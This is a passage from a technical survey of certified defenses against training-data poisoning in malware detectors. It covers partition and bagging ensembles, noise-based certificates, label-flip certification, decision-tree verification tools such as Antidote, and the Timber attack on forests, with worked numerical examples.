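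Attackers who react to the detector are a more serious problem. The confidence calculation assumes that the choice of test files does not depend on which bags the vendor drew. A criminal with a copy of the detector could try thousands of ransomware variants against the same 1,000 models and release one on which the models' votes are unrepresentative. The 99.9% confidence level would not apply to a file chosen this way. The vendor should also draw the bags with fresh randomness after collecting the data, because an attacker who could predict which rows the bags would use might put poisoned files in the rows that appear most often.

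DPA has neither weakness because its certificate covers the actual base models and counts all their votes. It requires no estimation, and the proof holds even for a file that an attacker chose after studying the models.

### Adding noise to the bags

The guarantee for plain bagging treats any bag that contains a poisoned sample as compromised, even if the attacker changed just one feature of that sample. Zhang and colleagues' BagFlip strengthens the guarantee against such small changes by adding random noise. It draws a bag as before, then keeps each feature value with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with another value at random. It can do the same to labels and, to defend against backdoor attacks, to the test file. The clean and poisoned versions of a sample can then produce the same noisy result, so a small change by the attacker may have no effect.

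Zhang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny example. The training set has two images, each with a single black or white pixel. Each bag contains one image, and noise leaves its pixel unchanged with probability 0.8. The attacker flips the pixel of image 2. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability before poisoning | Probability after poisoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
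| Image 2, with its original colour | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Image 1, with its original colour | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Image 1, with the opposite colour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Image 2, with the opposite colour | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose the winning verdict has a probability of 0.95 before poisoning. The vendor needs to know how far that probability could fall, whichever outcomes produce the winning votes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies the worst case. In that case, the winning votes come from the outcomes that poisoning makes rarer, starting with those whose probability falls by the largest factor and continuing until their original probabilities add up to 0.95.

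The first outcome contributes 0.4 to that total before poisoning but only 0.1 after. The two outcomes for image 1 contribute 0.5 both before and after. The remaining 0.05 must come from the last outcome, where probabilities quadruple, so it becomes 0.2. The winner's probability after poisoning is therefore at least 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the verdict is safe. Plain bagging could not certify a verdict with the same 0.95 probability, because half of its bags contain the modified image and its lower bound would be 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

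Real data has far too many outcomes to list. Zhang and colleagues group those with the same ratio, and save more time by ignoring bags with many poisoned samples, which are very rare. For example, with bags of 150 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only about one bag in 80,000 contains more than six. On MNIST, this shortcut cut the preparation time for the certificates from 85 hours to 2, compared with 16 seconds for plain bagging. The preparation produces a table of radii for every possible vote count, so once the models have voted on a new file, certifying it takes only a lookup.

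BagFlip improves most on plain bagging when the attacker can change only a few features of each sample. But noise makes the base models less accurate, so BagFlip can also do worse than plain bagging. This happened on MNIST when the attacker could rewrite whole samples and when the attacker could change only labels. On EMBER, BagFlip's advantage was clearest at the higher poisoning rates. The method needs features with few possible values, so Zhang and colleagues reduced each EMBER feature to two values, which discards much of the detail in a quantity such as file size. The guarantee covers only changes to existing samples, not files that an attacker adds to a feed.

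### One calculation for many kinds of noise

Each new kind of noise used to require a new proof. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe a general method for building certificates from separate components. The vendor chooses how to draw the bags and what noise to add to features, labels and test files. The noise can be continuous, such as Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, so features don't have to be reduced to a few values.

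An f-divergence is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a distribution μ before poisoning and μ′ after it, the definition is

D_f(μ′ ‖ μ) = the average under μ of f(μ′/μ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Each choice of f gives a different measure. The simplest to interpret is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. If poisoning changes the distribution of noisy bags by a total variation of at most τ, the winner's probability can fall by at most τ, so with two verdicts the certificate requires p > 0.5 + τ.

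To find τ, Rose and Oprea pair each bag from the original dataset with the bag that uses the same rows of the poisoned one. They then group the pairs by s, the number of poisoned samples in the bag:

τ = Σ P(s) · δ(s), summed over s = 0, 1, …, k.

P(s) is the binomial probability of drawing s poisoned samples, and δ(s) is the most that s poisoned samples can change the distribution of a noisy bag. The bagging certificate is the case without noise. A bag with no poisoned samples is then unchanged, so δ(0) = 0, and any poisoned sample may change the bag completely, so δ(s) = 1 for s ≥ 1. The sum is therefore the probability of drawing at least one poisoned sample, 1 − q, and the condition is again p > 1.5 − q.

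Adding Gaussian noise to the features reduces the other terms. Suppose 0.15% of the samples are modified, each bag holds 300, and the attacker can move each modified sample by at most one standard deviation of the noise. One poisoned sample then changes the distribution of a bag by at most 0.38 instead of 1, and two change it by at most 0.52. The total τ falls from 0.36 to 0.15, so the winner needs a probability of 65% instead of 86%. Whether this helps depends on how much accuracy the base models lose by training on noisy data.

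Total variation alone often gives a weaker certificate than necessary. In the example with two images, it equals 0.3, which gives a lower bound of 0.65 instead of 0.8. Rose and Oprea therefore also use hockey-stick divergences, which measure how far an event's probability after poisoning can exceed a chosen multiple of its probability before. In the example, no outcome becomes more than four times as likely, so the 5% of votes against the winner can grow to at most 20%, which gives the bound of 0.8.

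With the full family of these divergences, the framework reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly. It also shows that the certificates may be smaller than necessary, because BagFlip's calculation allows for a learner that knows which training sample each noisy copy came from, and real base models never receive this information. If the two images in the example originally had the same colour and label, a learner could not tell their noisy copies apart, and the lower bound would rise from 0.8 to 0.875.

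Rose and Oprea tested the framework only on images, from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The benefit of Gaussian noise depended heavily on a tight limit on how far the attacker could move each image. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the certified radius was much larger than for plain bagging at a distance of 1, but the advantage almost disappeared at a distance of 2. Label noise improved on plain bagging only when the classifier had to distinguish two classes, such as ones and sevens.

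The framework's threat model also excludes insertions and deletions, so it does not cover a criminal who uploads new files to a public feed. It covers an attacker who can alter stored samples, but only if the vendor can justify a limit on how much the attacker can change the samples' features. For uploaded files, the vendor would need to use the plain bagging certificate or DPA instead.

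## Can a closer analysis of the ensemble give a larger guarantee?

The certificates for DPA and bagging use only the vote count. They assume that one poisoned sample can reverse the vote of any base model trained on it. If a vendor could show that some poisoned samples do less damage, the certified radius would grow. Several methods do this, but researchers have tested them mainly on image datasets with ten or more classes. Some of the gains shrink or disappear when there are only two classes, as in malware detection.

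### Overlapping parts

Finite aggregation, which Wang and colleagues developed from DPA, trains each base model on several small parts of the data instead of one larger part. The vendor hashes the files into k × d small parts and trains k × d base models, each on d parts, with every part used by d models. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, as in DPA with k parts. A poisoned sample also still reaches 1/k of the models, but these are a known group of d models whose votes the vendor can check.

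Suppose there are 15 small parts and 15 base models, each trained on three of the parts, and a file gets ten votes for malware and five for benign. One poisoned sample reaches three models. If all three had voted for malware, the attacker could change the result to 8–7 for benign. But if only two of the three models trained on each part voted for malware, the attacker can change only two of those votes. The vote is still 8–7 for malware, so the verdict has a radius of 1.

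Let w be the number of winning votes in a group. With two verdicts, Wang and colleagues' theorem reduces to a short condition. The verdict withstands r poisoned samples if

2 · (the sum of the r largest values of w) ≤ a − b − t,

where a and b are again the votes for and against the verdict, and t allows for ties. When d = 1, this is the DPA certificate.

On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy against ten additions or removals rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gains were 3.1 percentage points on MNIST and 4.8 on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Accuracy without poisoning hardly changed, but training took d times as long.

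The gain comes from groups in which some models had already voted against the winner, since the attacker gets nothing from reversing those votes. Such groups matter little when a malware detector's vote is lopsided. The table applies the condition to malware verdicts from a detector with k = 3,000, assuming the dissenting votes fall on the groups at random. The last column is a limit for any d, because the average of the r largest values of w cannot be lower than the overall average of w.

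| Votes for malware | Radius with DPA | With d = 16 | With d = 32 | Limit for any d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 299 | about 330 | about 355 | 499 |
| 80% | 899 | 899 | about 934 | 1,124 |
| 90% | 1,199 | 1,199 | 1,199 | 1,333 |
| 100% | 1,499 | 1,499 | 1,499 | 1,499 |

At 80%, the vendor would have to train 96,000 base models instead of 3,000 to raise the radius by 4%. Finite aggregation helps most with close votes, where the radius is already small.

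As d grows without limit, finite aggregation becomes a form of bagging in which each sample enters each base model's training set independently with probability 1/k. Wang and colleagues use this link to explain why DPA often does better than bagging in practice. On CIFAR-10, DPA certified more than 46% of test images against ten poisoned samples, while bagging certified less than 40%. The usual bagging certificate uses only the overall margin, not the votes of the specific models trained on a given sample. Its radius is also smaller because the margin has to be estimated statistically.

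### A second vote

Rezaei and colleagues' run-off election adds a second round of voting, in which every base model chooses between the top two classes according to the scores it gave them. In DPA, by contrast, a model that votes for a third class does nothing to widen the gap between the top two. Suppose three of seven models vote for cat, two for dog and two for other animals. Cat leads by one vote, but if the last two models both score cat above dog, cat wins the second round 5–2.

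The certificate has to cover attacks on either round. An attacker could raise two other classes above the winner in the first round, or replace the runner-up with a class that would do better in the second. Rezaei and colleagues calculate how many poisoned samples each attack would require and use the smallest number.

With only two labels, malware and benign, the theorem gives the same guarantee as DPA. Both labels always reach the second round, so an attacker cannot eliminate the winner in the first. Each model then repeats its first vote, and the attacker needs at least ⌈(a − b + 1 − t)/2⌉ poisoned samples to change the result, where the brackets mean rounding up. The certified radius is one less than this, which always equals DPA's ⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋.

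So the direct gains from the run-off, up to 4.7 points on MNIST and about 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, do not carry over to a malware detector, though they might to a classifier that sorts malware into families.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of more than 27 points over finite aggregation, but most of it came from averaging models, not from the run-off. They trained up to 32 models on each part with different random seeds and averaged their scores to produce that part's single vote. Adding the run-off to these averaged models raised certified accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Averaging can work with two verdicts, since it makes each part's vote more accurate and leaves the proof unchanged, but its benefit is hard to predict. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, going from 16 to 32 models per part raised certified accuracy against 20 changes from 27% to 48%. On GTSRB, the same step raised it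 from 58.0% to only 58.4%.

### Measuring how much poison a base model can take

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that one poisoned sample is enough to change a base model's vote. Their method, EnsembleCert, covers attackers who change labels but not files. For each base model, it requires the smallest number of labels in that model's part of the training data that an attacker must flip to reverse its vote on file x.

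With two possible verdicts, an attacker must reverse f = ⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋ + 1 votes to overturn the result, and will choose the models that take the fewest flips to reverse. The certified radius is therefore the sum of the f smallest flip counts among the models that voted for the winning verdict, minus one. In the earlier 7–3 vote for malware, the attacker has to reverse two votes. If the two easiest models to reverse take four and six flips, the radius is 9. Under DPA, each model is assumed to take one flip, so the radius is 1. With more than two classes, the attacker has several options for each model, and finding the combination that takes the fewest flips requires time that grows with the square of the number of parts.

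The harder problem is finding the costs. A second method, ScaLabelCert, does this for extremely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler type of model that compares each new file with the training files. If the vendor restricts such a network strongly enough during training, every training file gets the same weight, whatever its label. The verdict on x is then the sign of

Σ yᵢ · Qᵢ(x),

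where yᵢ is +1 if training file i has the label "malware" and −1 if it has the label "benign", and Qᵢ(x) measures the similarity between that file and x as the network represents them. Flipping a label reverses the sign of one term. The attacker's best plan is therefore to flip the labels that contribute most to the verdict until the total changes sign. If the contributions are 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, the total is 10. The first flip reduces it to 0 and the second to −6, so the cost is two. For two classes this cost is exact, and finding it takes little more than sorting the training files.

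Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens. As in SS-DPA, the base models shared features learned without labels. On CIFAR-10 with ten parts, half of the correctly classified images could withstand at least 219 flipped labels, while the ordinary certificate can never exceed five. With 1,000 parts, the figure fell from 219 to 173. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200.

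DPA's radius depends on having many parts, but EnsembleCert's can be larger with fewer parts because a base model trained on more files can be harder to turn, and EnsembleCert takes this into account. When parts are very small, one flip is often enough to turn a model, and the two certificates agree. The result also depends on regularization, the penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. When regularization was very weak, a few flips could turn even a model trained on a large part, and more parts again gave a larger radius.

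Some of the best results came from not splitting the data. A single network on CIFAR-10 still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, while SS-DPA certified nothing beyond 500. When classifying only the digits one and seven, a single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the point where the best ensemble had fallen to zero. This task has just two classes, so the gain does not depend on having many.

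Like SS-DPA, EnsembleCert as tested suits a vendor who trusts the files and doubts only the labels, not one who relies on a public malware feed. It could handle other changes to the training data, but it would need a way to calculate how many of those changes it takes to alter each base model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe this as an open problem for clean-label attacks.

ScaLabelCert is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network, the error shrinks roughly as (ln w)/√w, where w is the number of neurons in the narrowest layer. ScaLabelCert also does not apply to boosted trees. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 5 seconds with 50 parts and nearly 2 minutes with 500, which would be slow for a detector that scans millions of files.

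### Following an attack through training

Another way to look inside a network is to track how far an attacker could shift its parameters during training. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At each training step, they widen these limits to allow for the effect the poisoned samples could have. If every network within the final limits classifies a file the same way, that classification is certified. The method needs only one model and covers changes to features as well as labels. It can also cover added and removed samples if the training procedure caps each sample's influence.

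The limits widen quickly because the calculation lets the attacker choose the worst samples for each parameter separately, which no real attack could do. The widening is worse in larger and deeper networks. The networks that Sosnin and colleagues trained from scratch were small. One, for predicting household electricity use, had a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. For larger image networks, they certified only the fine-tuning of the last layers, which had 100 neurons in a medical classifier and 100, 50 and 10 in a steering model.

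The budget is a number of poisoned samples per training batch, so it can't be compared directly with a radius for the whole dataset. The limits are tighter with two classes than with many, which is encouraging for malware detection. But in a comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, the method never did better than DPA with 3,000 models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used it to compute the costs for EnsembleCert with ordinary networks. This improved on the standard certificate, but the calculation was so slow that they had to limit the test to simple linear networks and a few parts.

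### Certifying a batch of verdicts

An attacker has to use the same poisoned training set against every file, so certified accuracy can make a detector look more vulnerable than it is. A collective certificate gives an upper bound on how many verdicts in a batch a single attack can change.

Suppose a detector has five base models and flags three files by 3–2 votes. Models 1, 2 and 3 flag file A, models 3, 4 and 5 flag file B, and models 1, 2 and 4 flag file C. Each file has a radius of 0, so certified accuracy against one poisoned sample is zero. But no model voted to flag all three files. An attacker who changes model 3's votes changes the verdicts on A and B but not C, and no other model would let the attacker change more. At least one of the three files will therefore keep its verdict, though the vendor cannot know which one.

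Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) turn this into an optimization problem in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. The task is to find the set of base models that an attacker with a given budget should corrupt to change as many verdicts as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so solving it exactly can take impractically long for large batches. The vendor can instead divide the batch into small groups, solve each one separately and add up the results. This gives a valid but weaker guarantee, because it assumes the attacker can choose a different attack for each group. With one file per group, it is the same as ordinary certification.

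Two of Chen and colleagues' four datasets have two classes. On one of these, Bank, they split the training data into 20 parts and certified 10,000 test verdicts.

| Poisoned samples | Verdicts at risk, certified one by one | Verdicts at risk, certified together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 282 |
| 5 | 5,314 | 5,070 |

The gain fell from 30% to 5% because a larger budget gives the attacker many more combinations of models to choose from. There are 20 ways to choose one of 20 models to corrupt but 15,504 ways to choose five, and some of those combinations will affect most of the vulnerable files at once.

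The same experiment shows that using a fixed set of random bags is risky. With 20 bags of the same size as the parts, no verdicts were certified against two poisoned samples, while 9,009 were still certified with separate parts when each verdict was considered alone. An attacker who knows which samples appear in the most bags can reach more than half of the models by poisoning two samples. The certificate of Jia and colleagues assumes that the attacker does not know which samples these are.

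A vendor can use collective certificates to bound how far an attack could lower the overall detection rate. They don't enlarge the certified radius of any individual file, so they offer no extra protection against a criminal who only needs one piece of ransomware to get through.

### How much poison could any defense withstand?

Better analysis may eventually reach a limit that no method can pass. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes such a limit for each test input. Let m be the smallest number of clean training samples from which any plausible learner can classify the input correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that an attacker can reduce any plausible learner to random guessing on that input by adding or removing on the order of N/m samples in a training set of N.

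The reasoning starts with two possible worlds, one where programs with a certain feature are malicious and one where they are harmless, so the same file requires a different answer in each. If the worlds differ in only a share δ of their samples, a learner needs m samples to tell them apart, where m is on the order of 1/δ. An attacker can make a training set of N samples from one world look like it came from the other by replacing about δN of them, or about N/m.

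The paper proves the conjecture for three simplified problems: matching labels to perfectly separated clusters, memorizing unrelated examples, and distinguishing classes whose data follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread in every direction. In its experiments, automatic image alterations helped base models learn from less data. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and DPA's radius roughly doubled. On GTSRB, they needed between a quarter and a third as much, and the radius more than tripled. These results support the idea that more efficient learners make DPA stronger, but they are weaker evidence that no other defense could exceed the limit.

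A defense based on nearest neighbours, which classifies an image by its most similar training examples, had appeared to withstand far more poisoning than DPA when low accuracy was acceptable. In one experiment, DPA used a similar nearest-neighbour method for its base models and became about as robust. The apparent exception came from a more efficient learner, as the conjecture predicts.

The conjecture applies to one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates attackers who want to reduce accuracy across a whole test set, because different inputs may require different poisoned samples. Collective certificates use the same effect.

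The conjecture implies a low limit for rare malware families. Suppose that a family makes up one file in 100,000 and that no other malware resembles it. A training sample needs about 100,000 files before it is likely to include a member of the family, so m is about 100,000. In a training set of 600,000 files, N/m is then 6, which is the expected number of family members in the set. If the conjecture holds, no defense could reliably detect this family after an attack much larger than that. Many of the small families in EMBER2024 may share code or imported functions with more common malware, which would make m smaller and the limit higher. However, the experiments behind the conjecture did not include malware.

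DPA would have trouble with such a family even without an attack. The family's six files would reach at most six of 3,000 base models. If those six models detected the family and the other 2,994 voted benign, the detector would miss every new member, and its wrong verdict would have a certified radius of 1,494.

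## Can decision trees and forests be made provably robust?

Many malware detectors use ensembles of decision trees. Anderson and Roth trained boosted trees on EMBER in 2018, and *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also used boosted trees on EMBER features as the model to poison. DPA and bagging work with any learning method, including trees. But tree learners also follow simple, explicit rules, which researchers have used to prove results about a single tree without relying on a vote among models.

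### How one file can change a tree

A decision tree classifies a file by asking yes-or-no questions about its features. The learner chooses each question by how well it separates the labels in the training data. A common measure is Gini impurity. For two labels it equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of malware in a group of files. It is 0 when all the files have the same label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly mixed. The score of a question is

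score = n₁ · 2p₁(1 − p₁) + n₂ · 2p₂(1 − p₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of files that answer yes and no. The learner picks the question with the lowest score, then repeats the process within each group until it reaches a depth limit or the groups are pure. The final groups are called leaves, and the majority label in a leaf is the verdict for any new file that lands there.

Suppose a decision tree limited to one split is trained on ten files. An attacker wants to release a small piece of ransomware that imports an encryption function, and uploads one small, harmless program that imports the same function.

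| Question | Files answering yes | Files answering no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: imports encryption? | 4 malware, 1 benign | 1 malware, 4 benign | 3.20 |
| Before: larger than 1 MB? | 5 malware, 3 benign | 2 benign | 3.75 |
| After: imports encryption? | 4 malware, 2 benign | 1 malware, 4 benign | 4.27 |
| After: larger than 1 MB? | 5 malware, 3 benign | 3 benign | 3.75 |

Before the upload, the tree splits on whether a file imports encryption, and it flags the ransomware. Afterwards it splits on file size, and the ransomware is grouped with three small benign files. The new program was correctly labeled, and malware still outnumbers benign software among the files that import encryption, so the classification changed only because the learner chose a different feature to split on.

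In a large training set, one file rarely changes a decision tree's first question, which depends on every file. Questions further down depend on fewer files and change more easily, as Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) explain in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*.

### Training on every possible dataset at once

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool for proving that poisoned training samples could not have changed a given verdict. The attacker may have added up to n samples to the training set. Since nobody knows which ones, the tool has to show that removing any n or fewer samples would leave the verdict unchanged. Even with only 13 samples and n = 2, checking this directly would mean training 92 trees.

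Antidote instead uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that runs a program on a description of many inputs at once. Here the program is the tree learner, and the description is a pair ⟨T, n⟩, meaning "the samples in T, of which any n may be missing". For every question, Antidote calculates a range containing all the scores the question could have across the training sets that the pair describes. It discards a question only if another is certain to score better. For each remaining question, it updates the pair along only the branch that the test input x would take, because the rest of the tree doesn't affect the prediction for x.

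At each leaf it reaches, Antidote calculates the possible share of each label. In the toy set, one leaf holds seven white points and two black ones. If any two points are removed, at least 5/7 of the rest are white, so white is still the most common label. Antidote certifies the prediction for x if the same label is always the most common in every leaf that x could reach.

This method gives the right answer when applied to the 11 files after the criminal's upload, with n = 1. The score can range from 2.7 to 4.3 for the encryption question and from 2.9 to 3.8 for the size question. These ranges overlap, so Antidote must consider both questions. The two questions lead to different verdicts on the ransomware, so Antidote issues no certificate.

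Antidote never certifies a verdict that the attacker could have changed, but it fails to certify some that are safe. Much of this loss comes from merging cases. For example, if one of nine points may be missing and two possible questions would put x in different groups of five, the simplest description that covers both groups is all nine points with any five missing. That description also includes many training sets that could never occur. A slower mode keeps the cases separate. On depth-3 trees for black-and-white images of ones and sevens, with 64 added samples, the slower mode certified 52 of 100 test images and the faster one certified 15. The average times were 32 seconds and 0.7 seconds, respectively.

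Drews and colleagues tested trees of depth 1 to 4 on data about iris flowers and breast tumours, and on images of the digits one and seven. The training sets had between 120 and 13,007 samples, and none concerned malware. On greyscale digit images with trees of depth 2, their tool, Antidote, certified 38 of 100 test images against 64 added samples, or 0.5% of the training set. Each test image took about 800 seconds on average. For one image, Antidote proved that 192 added samples (1.5%) could not have changed the classification, a proof that covers about 10⁴³² possible training sets.

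These budgets are larger than the 0.25% ceiling of the 3,000-part detector, and the method needs only one ordinary tree. But running time rises steeply with depth. With black-and-white images and 64 added samples, the average was 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. With greyscale images at depth 3, every attempt exceeded the one-hour limit, even at a poisoning rate of 0.05%.

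Greyscale images are harder because a numerical feature allows many more possible splits. The learner places possible thresholds halfway between neighbouring values, and removing samples creates new neighbours. Drews and colleagues put the number of thresholds at roughly (n + 1) · |T| in the worst case, where n is the number of poisoned samples and |T| is the size of the training set. With 600 poisoned samples in EMBER, a single feature could have about 360 million thresholds. Antidote saves work by grouping similar thresholds, but EMBER has three times as many features as the image dataset and 46 times as many training samples.

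### Wrong labels and missing files

Antidote covers only samples the attacker has added. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends it to wrong labels, missing samples and combinations of all three. The paper mainly addresses biased data, such as unfair decisions in hiring records, but the same proofs apply to poisoning.

The main change is in how the tool calculates the range of possible shares for each label. In a leaf with 80 malware files and 20 benign ones, the true share of malware lies between 70% and 90% if up to ten labels are wrong. If up to ten files are missing, it lies between 80/110 and 90/110, or 73% and 82%. A missing file could have had any features, so the number of possible training sets can be infinite, but the calculation is just as short.

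Meyer and colleagues tested the extended tool on a survey of drug use, COMPAS (records for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend), and data about adults' incomes. The last three columns show the share of test inputs the tool certified when the given share of training labels might be wrong.

| Dataset | Training samples | Tree depth | Accuracy | 0.1% flipped | 0.4% flipped | 1% flipped |
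|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 1 | 76% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 7.1% |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 1 | 64% | 71.5% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 2 | 83% | 72.9% | 34.8% | out of memory |

These figures include wrong verdicts, so they are not certified accuracy. On COMPAS, the tool certified 71.5% of verdicts at the lowest of these rates, although only 64% of the tree's verdicts were correct. The results were worst on COMPAS because even the best first question separates its labels poorly, so a few flips can make another question score better.

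Trusting part of the training data can raise the certified share. When Meyer and colleagues allowed wrong labels only among women with a negative label in Adult Income, the certified share at 0.4% rose from 34.8% to 71.0%. A vendor could similarly treat its own vetted files as clean and allow for poisoning only in files from public feeds.

Both tools certify single trees, but they might also strengthen the guarantee for a vote among trees. EnsembleCert requires the number of labels an attacker must flip to reverse each base model's prediction, and the extended Antidote can provide a lower bound on that number for shallow trees. Neither Meyer and colleagues nor Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this combination, and it could be slow. Antidote averaged 26 seconds at depth 3 on a set of 456 tumour records with 30 features. At that speed, checking 3,000 trees would take almost 22 hours for each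 file certified.

### Why an ordinary forest has almost no certificate

A random forest trains many trees independently and takes a majority vote. Each tree learns from its own random sample of the training data and considers only some of the features. This is a form of bagging, so a vendor might expect the bagging certificate to apply.

The bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues does not cover a standard random forest, because the forest's bags are as large as the training set. If an attacker modifies one sample, the chance q that a bag misses it is only about 1/e, or 37%. The certificate requires p > 1.5 − q, where p is the winning class's share of the vote, so p would have to exceed 113%, which is impossible even if every tree agrees. If the attacker adds one sample, p would have to exceed e/2, or 136%. More trees would not help, because the condition already assumes an infinite number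 of them.

Removals are a small exception, because the condition for them is p > 1 − q/2. A verdict with more than 82% of the vote is safe against the removal of any one file, and 97.5% is enough for three. As with Antidote, a vendor can read this as a guarantee that the verdict would have been the same without the files an attacker has already added. But three files are only one in 200,000 of EMBER's labelled training samples.

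Smaller bags solve the problem, but only if they are very small. For a forest to withstand 600 modified samples in EMBER, each tree could train on at most 692 files, about a thousandth of the data.

### Attacks on forests

The lack of a certificate doesn't prove that forests are easy to poison. Calzavara and colleagues tested how vulnerable they are with Timber, an attack designed for trees. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and can flip labels in one class. Timber tries each possible flip, measures the loss of accuracy, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats. Retraining the whole tree each time would be too slow, so the attack first identifies which flips could change each split. It then retrains only the branch below the first split that a flip could change. For forests, Timber does this in every tree.

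The experiments used four public datasets and small forests of 2 to 15 trees, each trained on all the samples instead of a random bag. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, after Timber flipped 10% of the labels. One defense corrected labels that disagreed with those of similar samples. The other was Chen and colleagues' hash-based bagging.

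| Dataset | No attack | Timber, no defense | Timber, corrected labels | Timber, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase (email) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Bagging restored most of the score on three datasets but little of it on Musk2. The defense used at most 40 base models, so it could not certify a verdict against more than 20 flips, while attacking 10% of Musk2 or Spambase means several hundred flips. The weak result on Musk2 therefore doesn't contradict the certificates.

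Forests also did badly on malware data when Bhargava and Stamp (2025) flipped labels at random in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*. The models sorted 8,054 Windows malware files into seven families. The random forest's accuracy started at about 98% and fell almost in proportion to the number of flips, while a support vector machine's hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. XGBoost and LightGBM were only slightly more robust than the forest, but plain gradient boosting held up nearly as well as the best neural network. All three boosting methods build trees in a similar way and had similar accuracy on clean data, so a vendor can't infer a detector's robustness from the type of model.

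### Boosted trees

A boosted ensemble adds up its trees' outputs instead of counting votes as DPA does. *ZKBoost* (2026) notes that every stage of training depends on the predictions of all earlier trees. A poisoned sample that changes the first tree therefore also changes the errors that the second tree learns from, and so on. Because no tree is certain to stay the same, there are no safe votes to count.

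Boosting also rules out Antidote's main shortcut, which is to follow only the test input's path through a single tree. In boosting, the second tree depends on the first tree's errors on all the training files, so Antidote would have to track a range of possible predictions for each file through every round.

Calzavara and colleagues encountered the same dependence when they considered extending Timber to boosting, and left the problem for future work. The lack of a specialised attack is therefore not evidence that boosted trees are safe. *ZKBoost* certifies the training of boosted trees only in the sense that it produces a cryptographic proof that a company ran the training correctly. A correct run on poisoned data would also produce a valid proof.

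A vendor can get certificates for boosted trees or random forests by using them as base models in DPA. Each part of the data gets its own complete ensemble, which casts one vote. With 3,000 parts and 100 trees per ensemble, the detector has 300,000 trees but only 3,000 votes. The usual conditions for DPA apply. For example, LightGBM groups feature values into bins before training, so it must set the bin boundaries separately for each part.

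### Forests inside a vote

In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) tested an ensemble of random forests that vote on each sample. One of their four datasets records how often Android apps make particular sequences of three system calls. It has 11,607 training samples and 2,901 test samples, split about evenly between malware and benign apps. Anisetti and colleagues flipped labels at random, then trained up to 21 forests on separate parts of the data.

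| Forests | Accuracy, no flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 96.5% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 98.1% | 96.7% | 84.0% |
| 9 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 93.7% |
| 21 | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 96.2% |

Splitting the data among 21 forests reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. With 35% of the labels flipped, the single forest lost 22.6 points, while the vote of the 21 forests lost only 0.9. Training the 21 forests in parallel on a 16-core machine also took less time than training the single forest.

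This result likely arises because forests trained on different files make different mistakes, which the vote averages out. The certificate cannot explain it, because a unanimous vote of 21 forests certifies a verdict against at most 10 poisoned samples, and here there were about 4,060. That many random label flips reach every part of the data, so all 21 forests learned from many wrong labels.

Random label flips are also a weak test. On Spambase, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of Anisetti and colleagues' single forest by 3.2 points. Flips chosen by the Timber attack, at the same rate and also on Spambase, lowered the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.70. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different forests and measures, but Calzavara and colleagues left random flips out of their results because those flips did so little damage. A criminal protecting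 one ransomware family would concentrate on files that resemble it. Changing feature values at random hardly affected even the single forest, so those tests provide little evidence about deliberate clean-label poisoning.

The way Anisetti and colleagues divided the data also weakens the proof. They hashed each sample's features to put it in one of 21 groups, as in DPA, but then assigned the samples in each group in turn to 21 training sets, so that every forest received an equal share of every group. The forest a sample goes to therefore depends on its position in its group, which depends on the other samples in that group.

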